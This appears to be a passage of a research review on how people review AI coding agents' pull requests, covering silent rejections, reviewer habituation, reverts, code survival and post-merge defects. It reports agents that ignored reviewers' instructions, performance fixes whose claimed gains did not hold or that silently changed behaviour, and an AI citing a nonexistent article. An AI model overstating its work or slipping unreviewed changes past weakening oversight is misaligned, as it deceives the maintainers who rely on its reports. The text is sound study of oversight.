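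The share of closed PRs with no stated reason also varied by agent. It was 82.6% for both Codex and Cursor and 80.7% for Copilot, but only 49.5% for Devin and Claude Code, below the human rate. Devin's figure is low partly because Devin posts a message when it closes an inactive PR, which the annotators counted as a reason.

So closing agent PRs without a reason isn't by itself evidence that maintainers treat agents with more contempt or less care than they treat humans. Comparing rejected agent and human PRs submitted by the same people to the same projects would be more informative. Watanabe and colleagues had such matched PRs, including 51 rejected human ones, but classified the reasons only for the agents' rejections.

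### The reasons people give

When there is a reason, it often has little to do with the quality of the code. Abujadallah and colleagues' 306 rejected fixes break down as follows:

- 151 had no clear reason
- 53 closed automatically after a period of inactivity
- 31 were incorrect, incomplete, based on a misunderstanding or in the wrong repository
- 26 failed because the agent stopped working, produced nothing usable or reached a usage limit
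- 23 had lost their relevance, usually because another PR replaced them
- 22 failed CI or broke existing functions

Most of the judgments about the code are in the third and last groups, which together make up only 17% of the sample. Some PRs in the fourth group had no code to judge. One developer closed a Devin PR after the agent became unreachable.

The study cites a 46.4% rejection rate for these agents' fixes as its motivation. That rate excludes fixes that were still open. Projects had rejected 39.7% of all the fixes, including the open ones.

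Ehsani and colleagues found more technical failures across all kinds of agent PRs. Of the 562 PRs they could still read, 142 were duplicates and 99 had failed automated tests or builds. Another 34 were incorrect or incomplete, and 24 proposed features the project didn't want. In nine cases, the agent repeatedly failed to follow a reviewer's instructions.

People rarely cite distrust of AI code as a reason for rejecting a PR. Annotators found one such case among Watanabe and colleagues' 92 rejections, one among Nakashima and colleagues' 545, and four among Rabbi and colleagues' 219. In Watanabe and colleagues' case, the contributor withdrew the PR over doubts about validating Claude's output. In Nakashima and colleagues' case, a project owner criticized the changes and promised to "name and shame such contributions with the SLOP badge." Distrust may still have motivated some of the rejections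 that came without a reason.

AI authorship is a much more visible reason for closure among PRs that maintainers have singled out as "AI slop", meaning low-value generated work. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for PR titles and labels that marked work this way, and found 1,786 such PRs in 76 repositories. Maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases, and in 117 they said little more than that the PR looked AI-generated. They objected to AI contributions on principle in only nine. Many gave ordinary technical reasons, such as changes that made no sense (122) or had no point (92).

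The abstract says that most of these closures had no stated reason, but the detailed results show that 439 of 1,779 (25%) had none. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, account for 339 of those. In the other projects, the share was about 10%. The overall share may therefore depend heavily on how a few busy projects handle unwanted PRs. Even in those projects, the closures weren't entirely unexplained, since submitters could infer something from the word "slop" about why the project didn't want the PR.

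### Rejection and abandonment

A maintainer may reject a PR without giving a reason, or the submitter or agent may abandon it by no longer working on it, and a person or a bot may close it later. Both appear as "closed, not merged", but only a rejection requires someone other than the submitter to decide on the change.

Automated tools close many of the PRs that look abandoned. Devin can withdraw its own PRs after seven days without activity, and inactivity accounted for 32.1% of the rejections of Devin's PRs in Nakashima and colleagues' sample. Many projects also use a stale bot, which by default marks a PR as stale after 60 days without activity and closes it a week later.

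An inactive PR doesn't show who stopped responding. In *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, which doesn't focus on agents, Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026) studied 14,234 stalled PRs in 19 projects that used a stale bot. They found missing replies and unclear next steps, but also failing checks and incompatible software that blocked progress. Ehsani and colleagues use "reviewer abandonment" for their largest category, 228 PRs without meaningful human interaction. The record doesn't justify that name, because it would look the same if the submitter had lost interest before anyone reviewed the PR.

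Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to measure abandonment more strictly under the name "ghosting". A PR counts as ghosted if it meets three conditions:

1. It closed without a merge.
2. It had received human feedback.
3. No new commit followed within 14 days of that feedback.

The study's overall figure is 3.8% of 2,364 PRs with human feedback, or about 90 PRs. Its summary of the findings gives 10% for agents in general, but that is the rate for Codex alone. The rate was 3.1% for Claude Code, 2.3% for Copilot and 0.9% for Devin.

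Even the lower figure doesn't show that the agent gave up. When a reviewer comments on a Codex PR, the developer usually has to pass the feedback to the tool, so a missing commit may mean that the developer lost interest. As written, the definition could also include a PR that a maintainer closes immediately after explaining that the project doesn't want the change, since no commit would follow. It excludes open PRs, however long their submitters have ignored them.

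Dao and colleagues suggest that human contributors handle this back-and-forth easily, but they didn't measure ghosting for human PRs. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier research that found most people who abandon a PR don't explain why either.

### What a silent rejection could mean

A maintainer may close a pull request without comment after reading it carefully and deciding against it. Long discussions can also end without a stated reason. Peralta and colleagues describe a Copilot PR in dotnet/aspire that was closed without a merge after extensive discussion, several commits and CI runs. People may also have discussed a change privately.

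Maintainers may also be triaging, rejecting a PR based on its title, size or author without reading the code. The slop PRs are the clearest sign of this. Maintainers themselves closed 90% of them, and half of the unmerged ones closed within about six and a half hours. Raskin and colleagues suggest that tired maintainers may stop giving reasons, or that maintainers may be following project instructions not to respond.

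Some projects have also made quick closure a rule. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found 188 measures against AI slop in project policies, 48.4% of which were to close PRs aggressively. Closing PRs quickly can be a sensible use of scarce time, and it keeps the code out, but it doesn't show that the maintainer would have noticed a fault in a more plausible PR.

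The third possibility is that the developer who set the agent to work no longer wanted the result. This is probably a common reason for silence on Codex PRs, since developers submit them under their own names, usually merge the successful ones themselves, and have little reason to write themselves an explanation. Withdrawal can explain very little about PRs flagged as slop, because their authors closed only 4.1% of them.

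No study has measured how common each explanation is. Nakashima and colleagues did test whether unexplained closures could be identified from three simple clues: the PR's author closed it, it closed quickly, and whoever closed it left no comment. Their best balanced rule, closure by the author within seven days, had an average F1 score of 69% across explained and unexplained PRs. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the rule finds.) The rule is meant to filter out unexplained PRs before researchers study the reasons for closure, so it doesn't show why those PRs were closed. It would also discard the PRs of most interest to research on oversight.

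Several traces could help separate the three explanations:

| Trace | Considered refusal | Triage | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who closed the PR | someone other than the developer who started the agent | someone other than that developer | the developer who started the agent |
| Time between the last commit and closing | enough to read the change | often very short, with several PRs closed in a row | any length |
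| Activity before closing | test runs, questions or comments on the code | little or none | often another attempt at the same task |
| What happened next | perhaps a different solution by a maintainer | usually nothing | perhaps a merged PR from the same developer |

The PR author's name isn't always enough to show whether a developer withdrew their own agent's PR. A developer who withdraws a Codex PR appears as its author, but Copilot opens PRs from its own account, so a developer who withdraws one appears to be someone else rejecting the bot's work. To identify these withdrawals, researchers would have to find out who assigned the task.

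Timing alone can't show whether a maintainer read a PR, because a maintainer may leave it open for a week and then close it unread. For a stronger test, researchers could take silently rejected and merged PRs of similar size from the same project, all with passing CI, and run new tests to look for faults that reviewers could have found only by reading the code. The rejected PRs should contain more of these faults than the merged ones if maintainers read the code, but about as many if they judged by the title or the author, unless those cues also happened to predict quality.

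Researchers could also ask the people who closed the PRs, preferably within a few days. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that reviewers decide whether an AI-written PR deserves their effort partly from its scope, its explanation and whether somebody takes responsibility for it. Reviewers can decide this before they write anything, so public records may never show it. Asking about specific closures would show how often people had read the code, although some may be reluctant to admit that they hadn't.

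## Whether reviewers grow less careful with experience

Someone who has approved fifty harmless agent PRs may read the fifty-first less closely. Psychologists call this habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition. To test for it, researchers have to follow the same reviewers over time rather than compare different ones, because some people are stricter than others from the start.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AIDev's detailed subset to study the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent PRs, with 11,429 reviews between them over about seven months. They put each person's reviews in date order and compared the first half with the second. For some measures, they compared the first and last tenths instead.

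| | Earlier | Later | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 30.1% | 36.8% | halves |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | probably tenths |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | tenths |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | tenths |
| Median time from opening the PR to the review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | halves |

The paper presents the fall in requests for changes as a comparison between the first and second halves, but its results give the same two numbers for the first and last tenths. Averaging the five tenths in each half gives about 8.9% and 6.7%, so the rate fell by about a quarter rather than by half.

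Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits these results best. The rise in approvals looks real, but it is much less clear that reviewers became less careful.

### How large is the rise?

The most reliable evidence comes from comparing each reviewer's earlier and later reviews. With every reviewer weighted equally, the average approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%, which is very unlikely to be chance. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change. The median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so one extra approval changes the rate for half of those reviews by about 12 points. The data therefore show a trend in the group but aren't enough to reliably identify which individuals changed.

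The paper's conclusion reports only a larger figure, 14.5 points, the rise from 27.9% in the first tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the last. What this rise shows depends on how the researchers formed the tenths. Suppose one person reviews 10 PRs and always approves 20% of them, while another reviews 200 and always approves 45%. If all reviews are sorted by whether they were someone's 1st, 10th or 100th, every review after the 10th comes from the second person, so the approval rate climbs from 32.5% to 45% although neither person changed. Dividing each person's own reviews into tenths avoids this problem.

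The paper's description allows either method. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), the follow-up study, describes its finer bins as percentiles of each reviewer's history, which suggests the safer method. Heavy reviewers still dominate, though. The follow-up's table of tenths covers only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, who wrote 74% of the total. Its approval rates match the original table exactly in four of the ten groups and come within 0.6 points in the rest. Such a close match would be unlikely if the original included the other 227 people, so it probably left most of them out too.

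Most of the difference between 14.5 and 6.1 points comes from comparing halves rather than the first and last tenths. A steady rise of 14.5 points from the first tenth to the last is 1.6 points per step, and the centers of the two halves are five steps apart, so the same trend would produce a difference of about 8 points between halves. The extra weight of heavy reviewers may account for the remaining 2 points.

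Both figures are shares of reviews, not of PRs, and one PR can receive several reviews from the same person. In the first tenth, about 61% of reviews only commented, without approving or requesting changes. A reviewer who comments twice on a PR and then approves it has an approval rate of 33% on that PR. If the next PR needs only one round of comments, the rate is 50%, though the reviewer approved both. Approval rates could therefore rise because agent PRs needed fewer rounds, without reviewers lowering their standards. Counting each reviewer's final decision on each PR would show whether this happened.

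### What the controls rule out

Yu and colleagues tried to separate experience from calendar time, since agents may simply have improved during 2025. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the number of earlier reviews and the date. The coefficient for experience was positive for 65% of reviewers, while the one for date averaged close to zero. But a person's review count and the date always rise together, and their effects are hard to separate with 17 reviews. A better test would compare people who started at different times, to see whether someone on their fiftieth review of an agent approves more than someone on their fifth, on the same day and in the same project.

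PR size did not fall over the period, so reviewers weren't simply getting smaller changes. The type of work doesn't seem to have become easier either. Pinna and colleagues found that both Copilot and Devin moved towards new features, which projects merge less often than documentation. People may also have learned to choose and describe tasks better, which neither PR size nor type of work measures.

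The researchers also looked at human PRs in the same repositories to see whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone. In January 2025, people approved in 30.7% of their reviews of agent PRs and 37.8% of their reviews of human PRs. By June, the approval rate for human PRs had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agent PRs was about 10 points higher. This counts against general leniency, but the comparison uses monthly totals because only 26 people had enough agent reviews in both periods to compare individually.

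The monthly totals also have problems. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, Devin was the only agent present in January, and Copilot and Codex didn't appear until May, so the agent figures for different months cover different tools. The human figures for July come from only 207 reviews, with an approval rate of 22.2%. Li and colleagues' first collection, which ended on 22 June, included a human sample almost the same size as Pinna and colleagues'. If nobody extended that sample, July's reviews could only concern PRs that had already been open for a while, and these are probably harder to approve. *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, which uses the same comparison, reports only that human approvals showed no directional change.

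The last control concerns people who reviewed several agents. If they became more lenient with all of them, an improvement in one agent couldn't explain the change. Average shifts were indeed similar for Codex, Copilot and Devin, at 9 to 10 points each. But only one or two people had enough reviews of more than one agent, so these averages mostly compare different people. The results for all repeat reviewers are less uniform:

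| Agent | Reviewers | Early approval rate | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's interval excludes zero. Copilot's agent had launched in May, so the shift among its reviewers happened within about 11 weeks, while the product was new to everyone.

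These controls don't address who is in the sample. Yu and colleagues studied 400 of the 2,494 people who had reviewed agent PRs. The sample excludes anyone who lost patience with agents and stopped before reviewing a tenth PR, and those people may well have been approving less over time.

### Did the agents improve?

Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they note that all four agents received updates during 2025, so better code could explain the rise in approvals. Merge rates offer a rough check on this explanation. Pinna and colleagues found that only Devin's merge rate rose consistently, while Copilot's stayed flat. If better code explained the rise in approvals, Devin's reviewers should have changed most, but the clear change was among Copilot's reviewers.

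Merging is a human decision, so this doesn't settle whether the code improved, but it is consistent with PRs needing fewer rounds of review. Copilot's users revise its work in public, and the reviewer is often the person who assigned the task. If those users learned to give clearer instructions, each PR would need fewer comments before approval, and the approval rate per review would rise even if the share of PRs merged did not.

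### Do fewer comments mean less care?

Yu and colleagues' main argument for habituation is that comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who had come to trust the agents for good reasons would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

But comments would fall anyway if approvals contain fewer of them than other reviews do. Take the extreme case in which approvals contain no inline comments and other reviews always contain the same number. In the first tenth, 72.1% of reviews were not approvals, so each of those had 1.01 / 0.721 = 1.40 comments. In the last tenth, 57.6% were not approvals, which predicts

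1.40 × 0.576 = 0.81 comments per review.

The actual figure was 0.79, so the change in the mix of reviews could explain nearly all of the drop. If approvals averaged 0.3 comments each, the change would still explain about two thirds of it.

The same problem affects the correlation of −0.56 between reviewers' change in approvals and their change in comments, which Yu and colleagues also cite as evidence of habituation. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate hardly changed wrote about as many as before. A general loss of effort should have reduced comments in the second group too. It would be more useful to compare early and late reviews with the same outcome, for example to see whether later approvals contained fewer comments than earlier ones.

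Some of the missing comments may also have been instructions to the agent. Duma and colleagues found that about a quarter of human comments on agent PRs were steering comments. If that holds for inline comments too, a reviewer who has learned to brief the agent properly would write fewer of them while reading the code just as carefully.

### Trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Each predicts something that approval and comment counts don't record:

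| Explanation | Why approvals rise | What would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | the work got better, or reviewers were too cautious at first | faulty changes get through no more often than before, and reviewers become stricter after a failure |
| Workload | reviewers have too little time for the number of PRs | scrutiny falls in busy weeks and recovers in quiet ones, for human PRs as well |
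| Habituation | a run of harmless PRs dulls attention | with the same workload and quality of code, reviewers miss more faults after a long run of harmless changes |

If reviewers start out cautious, some of the trust they gain later may be justified. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% rated their initial trust in AI-written PRs lower than in human ones. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, were also selective, checking less when they thought little was at stake and more when they didn't trust the AI. One became more careful after the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

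Experienced users may also supervise differently. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Counting approvals alone would have made them look less attentive. However, these figures compare people at different levels of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the start.

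The longer delays fit the workload explanation. When a review arrives after 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, the PR has probably spent most of the extra time in a queue. Developers also report this pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those asked what had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47% said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did this less often. But in Yu and colleagues' data, slower reviews were not significantly more likely to be approvals. Approvals of human PRs also did not rise, though they should have if overloaded reviewers were approving everything with little scrutiny.

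The clearest evidence of habituation comes from outside code review. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which the agent asked permission for its actions. Partway through, an obviously dangerous command replaced one of the requests. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Because the command was always dangerous, better work by the agent can't explain the decline.

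The testers may have been tired as well as habituated, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. They also had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. A permission request takes seconds to answer, while a PR may take an hour to review. Even so, studies of PRs need this kind of test, with known faults planted at different points in a reviewer's experience.

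### Looking for habituation in the wording of comments

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* tested whether the comments themselves became less informative. It adds the text of 10,104 inline comments but uses the same 400 people and 11,429 reviews, so it isn't an independent replication.

The comments showed no steady decline in variety of vocabulary, unpredictability of wording, references to specific code, or requests for action. Their average length also barely changed, from 17.6 words in the first tenth to 17.5 in the last. People wrote fewer comments per review, but those comments were about as long and specific as before. This is some evidence against the idea that reviewers were commenting without real effort, though these measures can't detect problems that reviewers no longer noticed.

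The researchers then used sentence embeddings, which turn each comment into a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged each person's early and late comments and measured the distance between the two averages. The distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled each person's comments. People's comments changed in different directions, so there was no common drift, such as towards shorter or vaguer remarks.

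This distance could come from the code rather than the reviewer. Someone who comments on a login page in March and a database in June will write about different things, however carefully they read both. Comments on the same PR also tend to be similar and to fall in the same half of a person's history. Random shuffling splits them up, so the shuffled halves have more similar averages than the chronological halves would, even for a reviewer who hadn't changed. Shuffling whole PRs would be a fairer comparison.

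A classifier built on the embeddings predicted whether five consecutive comments came from the later part of someone's history. Its F1 score was 0.74, compared with 0.71 for always answering "later". Even a perfect score would show only that late comments differ from early ones, not that they are less careful.

The researchers had also hoped that changes in the wording of comments might give early warning of rising approvals. Instead, changes in approval rates helped predict later changes in how often comments referred to specific code, and there was little sign that the wording helped predict approvals. A team watching the wording of comments for signs of habituation would probably notice nothing until after approvals had risen.

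### Less scrutiny per review, but more PRs reviewed

Agarwal and colleagues found that fewer agent PRs now merge without human review, which they describe as contrary to Yu and colleagues' result. Both findings can be true, because Agarwal and colleagues measured how many PRs people review, while Yu and colleagues studied how reviewers with experience behave during a review.

Suppose a project merges 100 agent PRs a month. At first, people review 50 of them and leave two comments on each. Later, they review 88 and leave one comment on each. The share of PRs with human review has risen, while comments per reviewed PR have halved. Reviewing more PRs could even cause the drop in comments, if the same few people do the additional reviews.

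The studies also cover different people and mostly different months. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, about when the decline in unreviewed merges began, while Agarwal and colleagues' data run to February 2026. Agarwal and colleagues also included projects with as few as ten stars, whereas Yu and colleagues required 100. Much of the decline came from projects that had previously merged every agent PR unreviewed, and these had few experienced reviewers who could have become habituated. Following the reviewers in these projects from their first agent PR would show whether they become less careful as they gain experience.

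## What happens to the code after it is merged

Comment counts measure how much people wrote about a change, but not whether they found its defects. Outcomes after the merge are a better test of review, because a defect that reaches the main branch has passed review.

The share of merged PRs with a defect depends on both how often authors submit faulty changes and how many of those changes reviewers stop, so it doesn't measure review alone. Suppose an agent opens 100 PRs, 20 of them faulty, and reviewers reject half of the faulty ones and merge the rest. The project merges 90 PRs, and 10 of them (11%) have a defect. A project that merged everything unread would have the same defect rate if 11% of its submissions were faulty.

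Researchers use four main measures, and each can mislead:

- A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. It usually means that somebody regretted the merge, but people often correct a defect instead of undoing the whole change, and a defect that nobody notices leaves no revert.
- Churn is the amount of code that people change again after adding it. They may rewrite code because it was bad or because the project is active and they are building on it.
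- Code survival is the share of added lines that remain unchanged after a given time. Lines can survive because they work well or because nobody uses them.
- A post-merge defect is a fault in merged code. Researchers usually infer it from a later bug fix, which misses undiscovered faults, or from an automated warning, which may be harmless.

### Revert rates

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged PRs from AIDev's popular repositories for 90 days.

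| Author | Merged PRs | Revert rate | Odds of a revert relative to human PRs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| Humans | 3,035 | 11.5% | |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |

These rates probably overstate how often projects reverted the PRs themselves. Kraishan took the file that each PR had changed most and counted a revert if any later commit to that file had a revert-style message, even though that commit could have undone somebody else's work.

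The human PRs also come only from 810 projects that had both human and agent PRs, while the agent figures include many PRs from other projects. Codex's low revert rate could partly reflect developers who work alone and fix a problem directly instead of reverting the change. It doesn't seem to result from the files being changed less often, since files in Codex PRs received slightly more follow-up commits than those in human PRs.

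Even an accurate count of reverts would say little about defects. Here is a made-up project that reverts 2% of both its human and its agent PRs:

| | Human PRs | Agent PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Merged with a defect | 50 | 150 |
| Reverted because of the defect | 15 | 15 |
| Reverted for another reason | 5 | 5 |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% |

The agent's defect rate is three times the human rate, but the project reverts only 10% of the agent's defective PRs, compared with 30% of the defective human ones. This could happen if the agent's defects were in rarely used features, or if developers asked the agent for a quick correction instead of reverting its work. Both groups end up with the same number of reverts, as they would if each had 50 defects and the project reverted the same share of them.

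Small samples also make revert rates imprecise. If a project reverts 6 of 300 merged PRs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. In Kraishan's data, the result for Claude Code is consistent with odds of a revert anywhere from 40% lower to 36% higher than for human PRs. Revert rates from a single project, such as Microsoft's dotnet/runtime, are imprecise for the same reason.

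### How long the code lasts

Studies of code survival have conflicting results. For *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) collected 111,969 PRs that humans and five agents opened between June and August 2025. They sampled 1,560 commits from merged PRs for each agent and for humans, and checked the added lines after three days, one week and three weeks.

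Nearly half of the human commits still had all their added lines after three days, a larger share than for any agent. This was also true after one and three weeks. The differences were statistically significant but small, with Cliff's δ between −0.05 and −0.14 (the scale runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no difference).

Some of this gap may come from how the study measured survival. Popescu and colleagues tracked the code in each PR's first substantive commit, starting from that commit rather than from the merge. Lines the agent replaced at a reviewer's request could therefore count as not surviving, so careful review could make agent code look less durable.

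Large commits are also less likely to survive unchanged. If each line independently had a 99% chance of remaining unchanged, a 60-line commit, the median size of human PRs in the study, would survive intact 55% of the time. A 376-line commit, the median size of Claude Code PRs, would survive intact only 2% of the time.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman and Shihab, 2026) found that agent code lasted longer than human code. The study followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged PRs in 215 AIDev repositories until the end of 2025, for at least five months each. It compared agent and human lines within the same repository, weighted each PR equally, and excluded third-party and generated code. By the end, people or agents had modified 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human lines.

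They summarized the difference as a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent and human lines are to be modified at any given moment. The ratio was 0.83 for all agents together, meaning agent lines were about 17% less likely to be modified. It was 1.01 in the first 14 days, so the gap appeared only later, mostly outside the period that Popescu and colleagues studied.

Copilot accounts for much of this result. Its hazard ratio was 0.75 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.94), while Devin's was 0.95 and not distinguishable from 1. The estimates for Cursor (1.81) and Claude Code (1.66) are above 1, but they come from only 44 and 31 PRs, and chance could explain both.

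In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, a follow-up on the same lines, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much such results depend on the method. They ran 88 analyses that differed in details such as how to trace a line through later commits and whether to count a renamed variable as a change. Code from the agents that developers supervise more closely, mainly Copilot, outlasted human code in more of these analyses than expected by chance.

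Whether Devin's code was modified sooner than human code depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses found this difference when they treated every line as independent. Only 3 found it after accounting for how one commit often changes many lines in the same repository.

Copied libraries also had a large effect on the comparison between human and agent code. They and generated files made up 34.1% of the human lines but under 4% of the agent lines, and updating a copied library can replace thousands of lines at once. Including these files and counting every line equally raised the share of modified human lines to 50.3%, which made agent code look far more durable.

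Churn results can conflict because studies measure churn differently. Claude Code had some of the highest churn in Popescu and colleagues' study and the lowest in Kraishan's. Popescu and colleagues measured the share of changed lines that were new or rewritten, so adding a feature to the same file counts as churn. Kraishan divided the number of later commits to one file by the size of the original PR. The median was 5.3 commits per 100 changed lines for humans and 0.5 for Claude Code. The typical PR was 52 lines for humans and 495 for Claude Code, so both rates work out to roughly two or three later commits. Most of the difference between the rates therefore comes from dividing by a much larger PR.

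### Follow-up fixes

A later bug fix is more informative than churn if researchers can show that it repaired the earlier change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for such fixes in projects with at least 500 stars. A candidate was a bug-fix PR that merged in the same repository within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files, not counting routine ones such as changelogs. A language model then judged whether each candidate repaired something the first PR had introduced. People checked 60 of the pairs the model accepted and agreed with it on 54.

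Of 4,505 merged agent PRs, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one, so a later fix to the same file is weak evidence that the earlier PR was faulty.

Over the same period, 3.68% of 2,012 agent PRs and 2.34% of 4,063 human PRs needed a verified fix. When PRs were compared only within the same repository, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs as for human PRs (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

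This is some of the best evidence that reviewers let more defects through in agent PRs, but the search for fixes was less thorough for human PRs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched only AIDev's PRs, which include just a sample of the human ones, so they missed many fixes that people wrote. People wrote 89% of the fixes found for human PRs and 27% of those found for agent PRs, so the missed fixes were mostly for human PRs.

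By a rough calculation, if the sample contained half of the human-written fixes, adding the other half would raise the rates to about 4.7% for agent PRs and 4.4% for human PRs. The comparison also didn't adjust for PR size, and a larger change has more code that could contain a defect.

Other evidence on bug fixes is mixed. According to Rahman and colleagues, a study by Xia and Miller covering 182 repositories found that agent code was replaced about as often as human code but was 1.49 times as likely to receive a corrective change at any given moment. When Rahman and colleagues applied that design to their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on how they classified commits. After they corrected for classification errors, bug fixes made up about 24% of changes to agent code and about the same share of changes to human code.

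Sorting commits by keyword can badly misclassify them. In the earlier study, a rule that searched for "auth" to identify security work also matched the "Co-authored-by" line in agents' commits. Preventive work then appeared to make up 29.7% of changes to agent code, compared with 18.8% for human code.

The studies also seem to disagree about who repairs agent code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes, while Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of all commits that modified agent code. Some of the difference is because fixes are only a small part of later work, but more of it is probably because the search for fixes included few human PRs.

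### Checking merged code directly

Researchers can also test merged code instead of waiting for someone to notice a problem. *Merged, Not Measured* did this for 30 agent fixes meant to make software faster. The researchers built the code from before and after each merge, ran the same operation at three workload sizes, and repeated each measurement 12 times per version. A fix counted as successful if the new code ran at least 5% faster on the largest workload, the difference was statistically clear, and the code reached any speed-up the PR had claimed.

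Eighteen of the agents' performance fixes achieved the claimed gain. Three made the code faster but by less than claimed, six made no meaningful difference and three made it slower. The researchers chose fixes that were practical to run, which favored small changes whose gains disappear easily, so the failure rate may be higher than for agents' performance fixes in general. They didn't run human fixes for comparison.

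More seriously for review, 14 of the 30 fixes changed the program's behavior in ways the description didn't mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or returned a different result on inputs it was meant to handle. One change to an access-control library could block a permission a user should have inherited. Another let clients bypass a rate limit once more than 1,024 were active.

Somebody reading the diff could have caught at least some such failures. The owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js merged a 19-line Codex change four minutes after opening it, with no review or comment. The change was supposed to cache frequency data, but the code never set the field it used to check whether the cached data was current, so the program kept recalculating it.

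In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns, on Python projects before and after 1,210 merged agent bug fixes. The fixes introduced 1,190 issues, of which 1,059 were "code smells" such as repeated text or overly complex functions. Another 83 were security-sensitive spots that a person should check, and 48 were likely bugs. The most common of these was calling a function with the wrong number of arguments.

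Only 190 of the 1,210 agent fix PRs (15.7%) studied by Cynthia and colleagues introduced quality issues, though they say such fixes do so frequently. A single Cursor PR accounted for 233 issues. Differences between agents were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of changed lines.

The study also concludes that a successful merge doesn't reliably indicate good code. It found that projects merged some code with warnings, but it didn't scan rejected PRs, so it can't show whether maintainers had kept out worse code. It had no human PRs for comparison either, and people may introduce just as many warnings when they fix bugs.

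Kraishan used text patterns to search 8,933 agent and human PRs, merged or not, for eight kinds of security weakness. The search found at least one weakness in 2.9% of agent PRs and 4.6% of human PRs. It found passwords or other credentials written into the code in 0.9% of agent PRs and 2.2% of human PRs.

Claude Code was the exception, with a possible weakness in 9.5% of its PRs, but its PRs were also far larger than human ones. These patterns can't confirm that a weakness is exploitable or detect a flaw in a program's logic, such as the one in the access-control library. The lower rate for agents therefore suggests that they make some familiar mistakes less often, but it doesn't establish that their code is safer overall.

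### Tests and other evidence in the pull request

Maintainers often merge agents' performance fixes without evidence that they work. In *Merged, Not Measured*, only 15% of the merged fixes included a measurement in the PR, compared with 20% of the rejected ones. About 65% of the merged fixes didn't change any tests. Agents changed tests in 37% of all their fixes, compared with 15% in an earlier study of performance fixes written by people, although the two studies covered different projects.

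New tests don't always check the improvement. Of the 28 re-run fixes whose tests also ran on the old code, 17 had tests that passed on it unchanged. One test in a rejected PR allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that had taken 0.04 milliseconds before the fix, so it would have failed only if the operation became more than 2,000 times slower.

*VeeReview* compared the evidence in 1,454 pairs of agent and human PRs, matched by repository, time and approximate size. For each PR, it looked at four kinds of work and whether a matching check accompanied them:

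- a stated requirement, and evidence that the change meets it
- a change to the behavior of the whole system, and a test of that behavior
- a change to how parts of the system connect, and a test of the connection
- a change to the logic of one part, and a unit test

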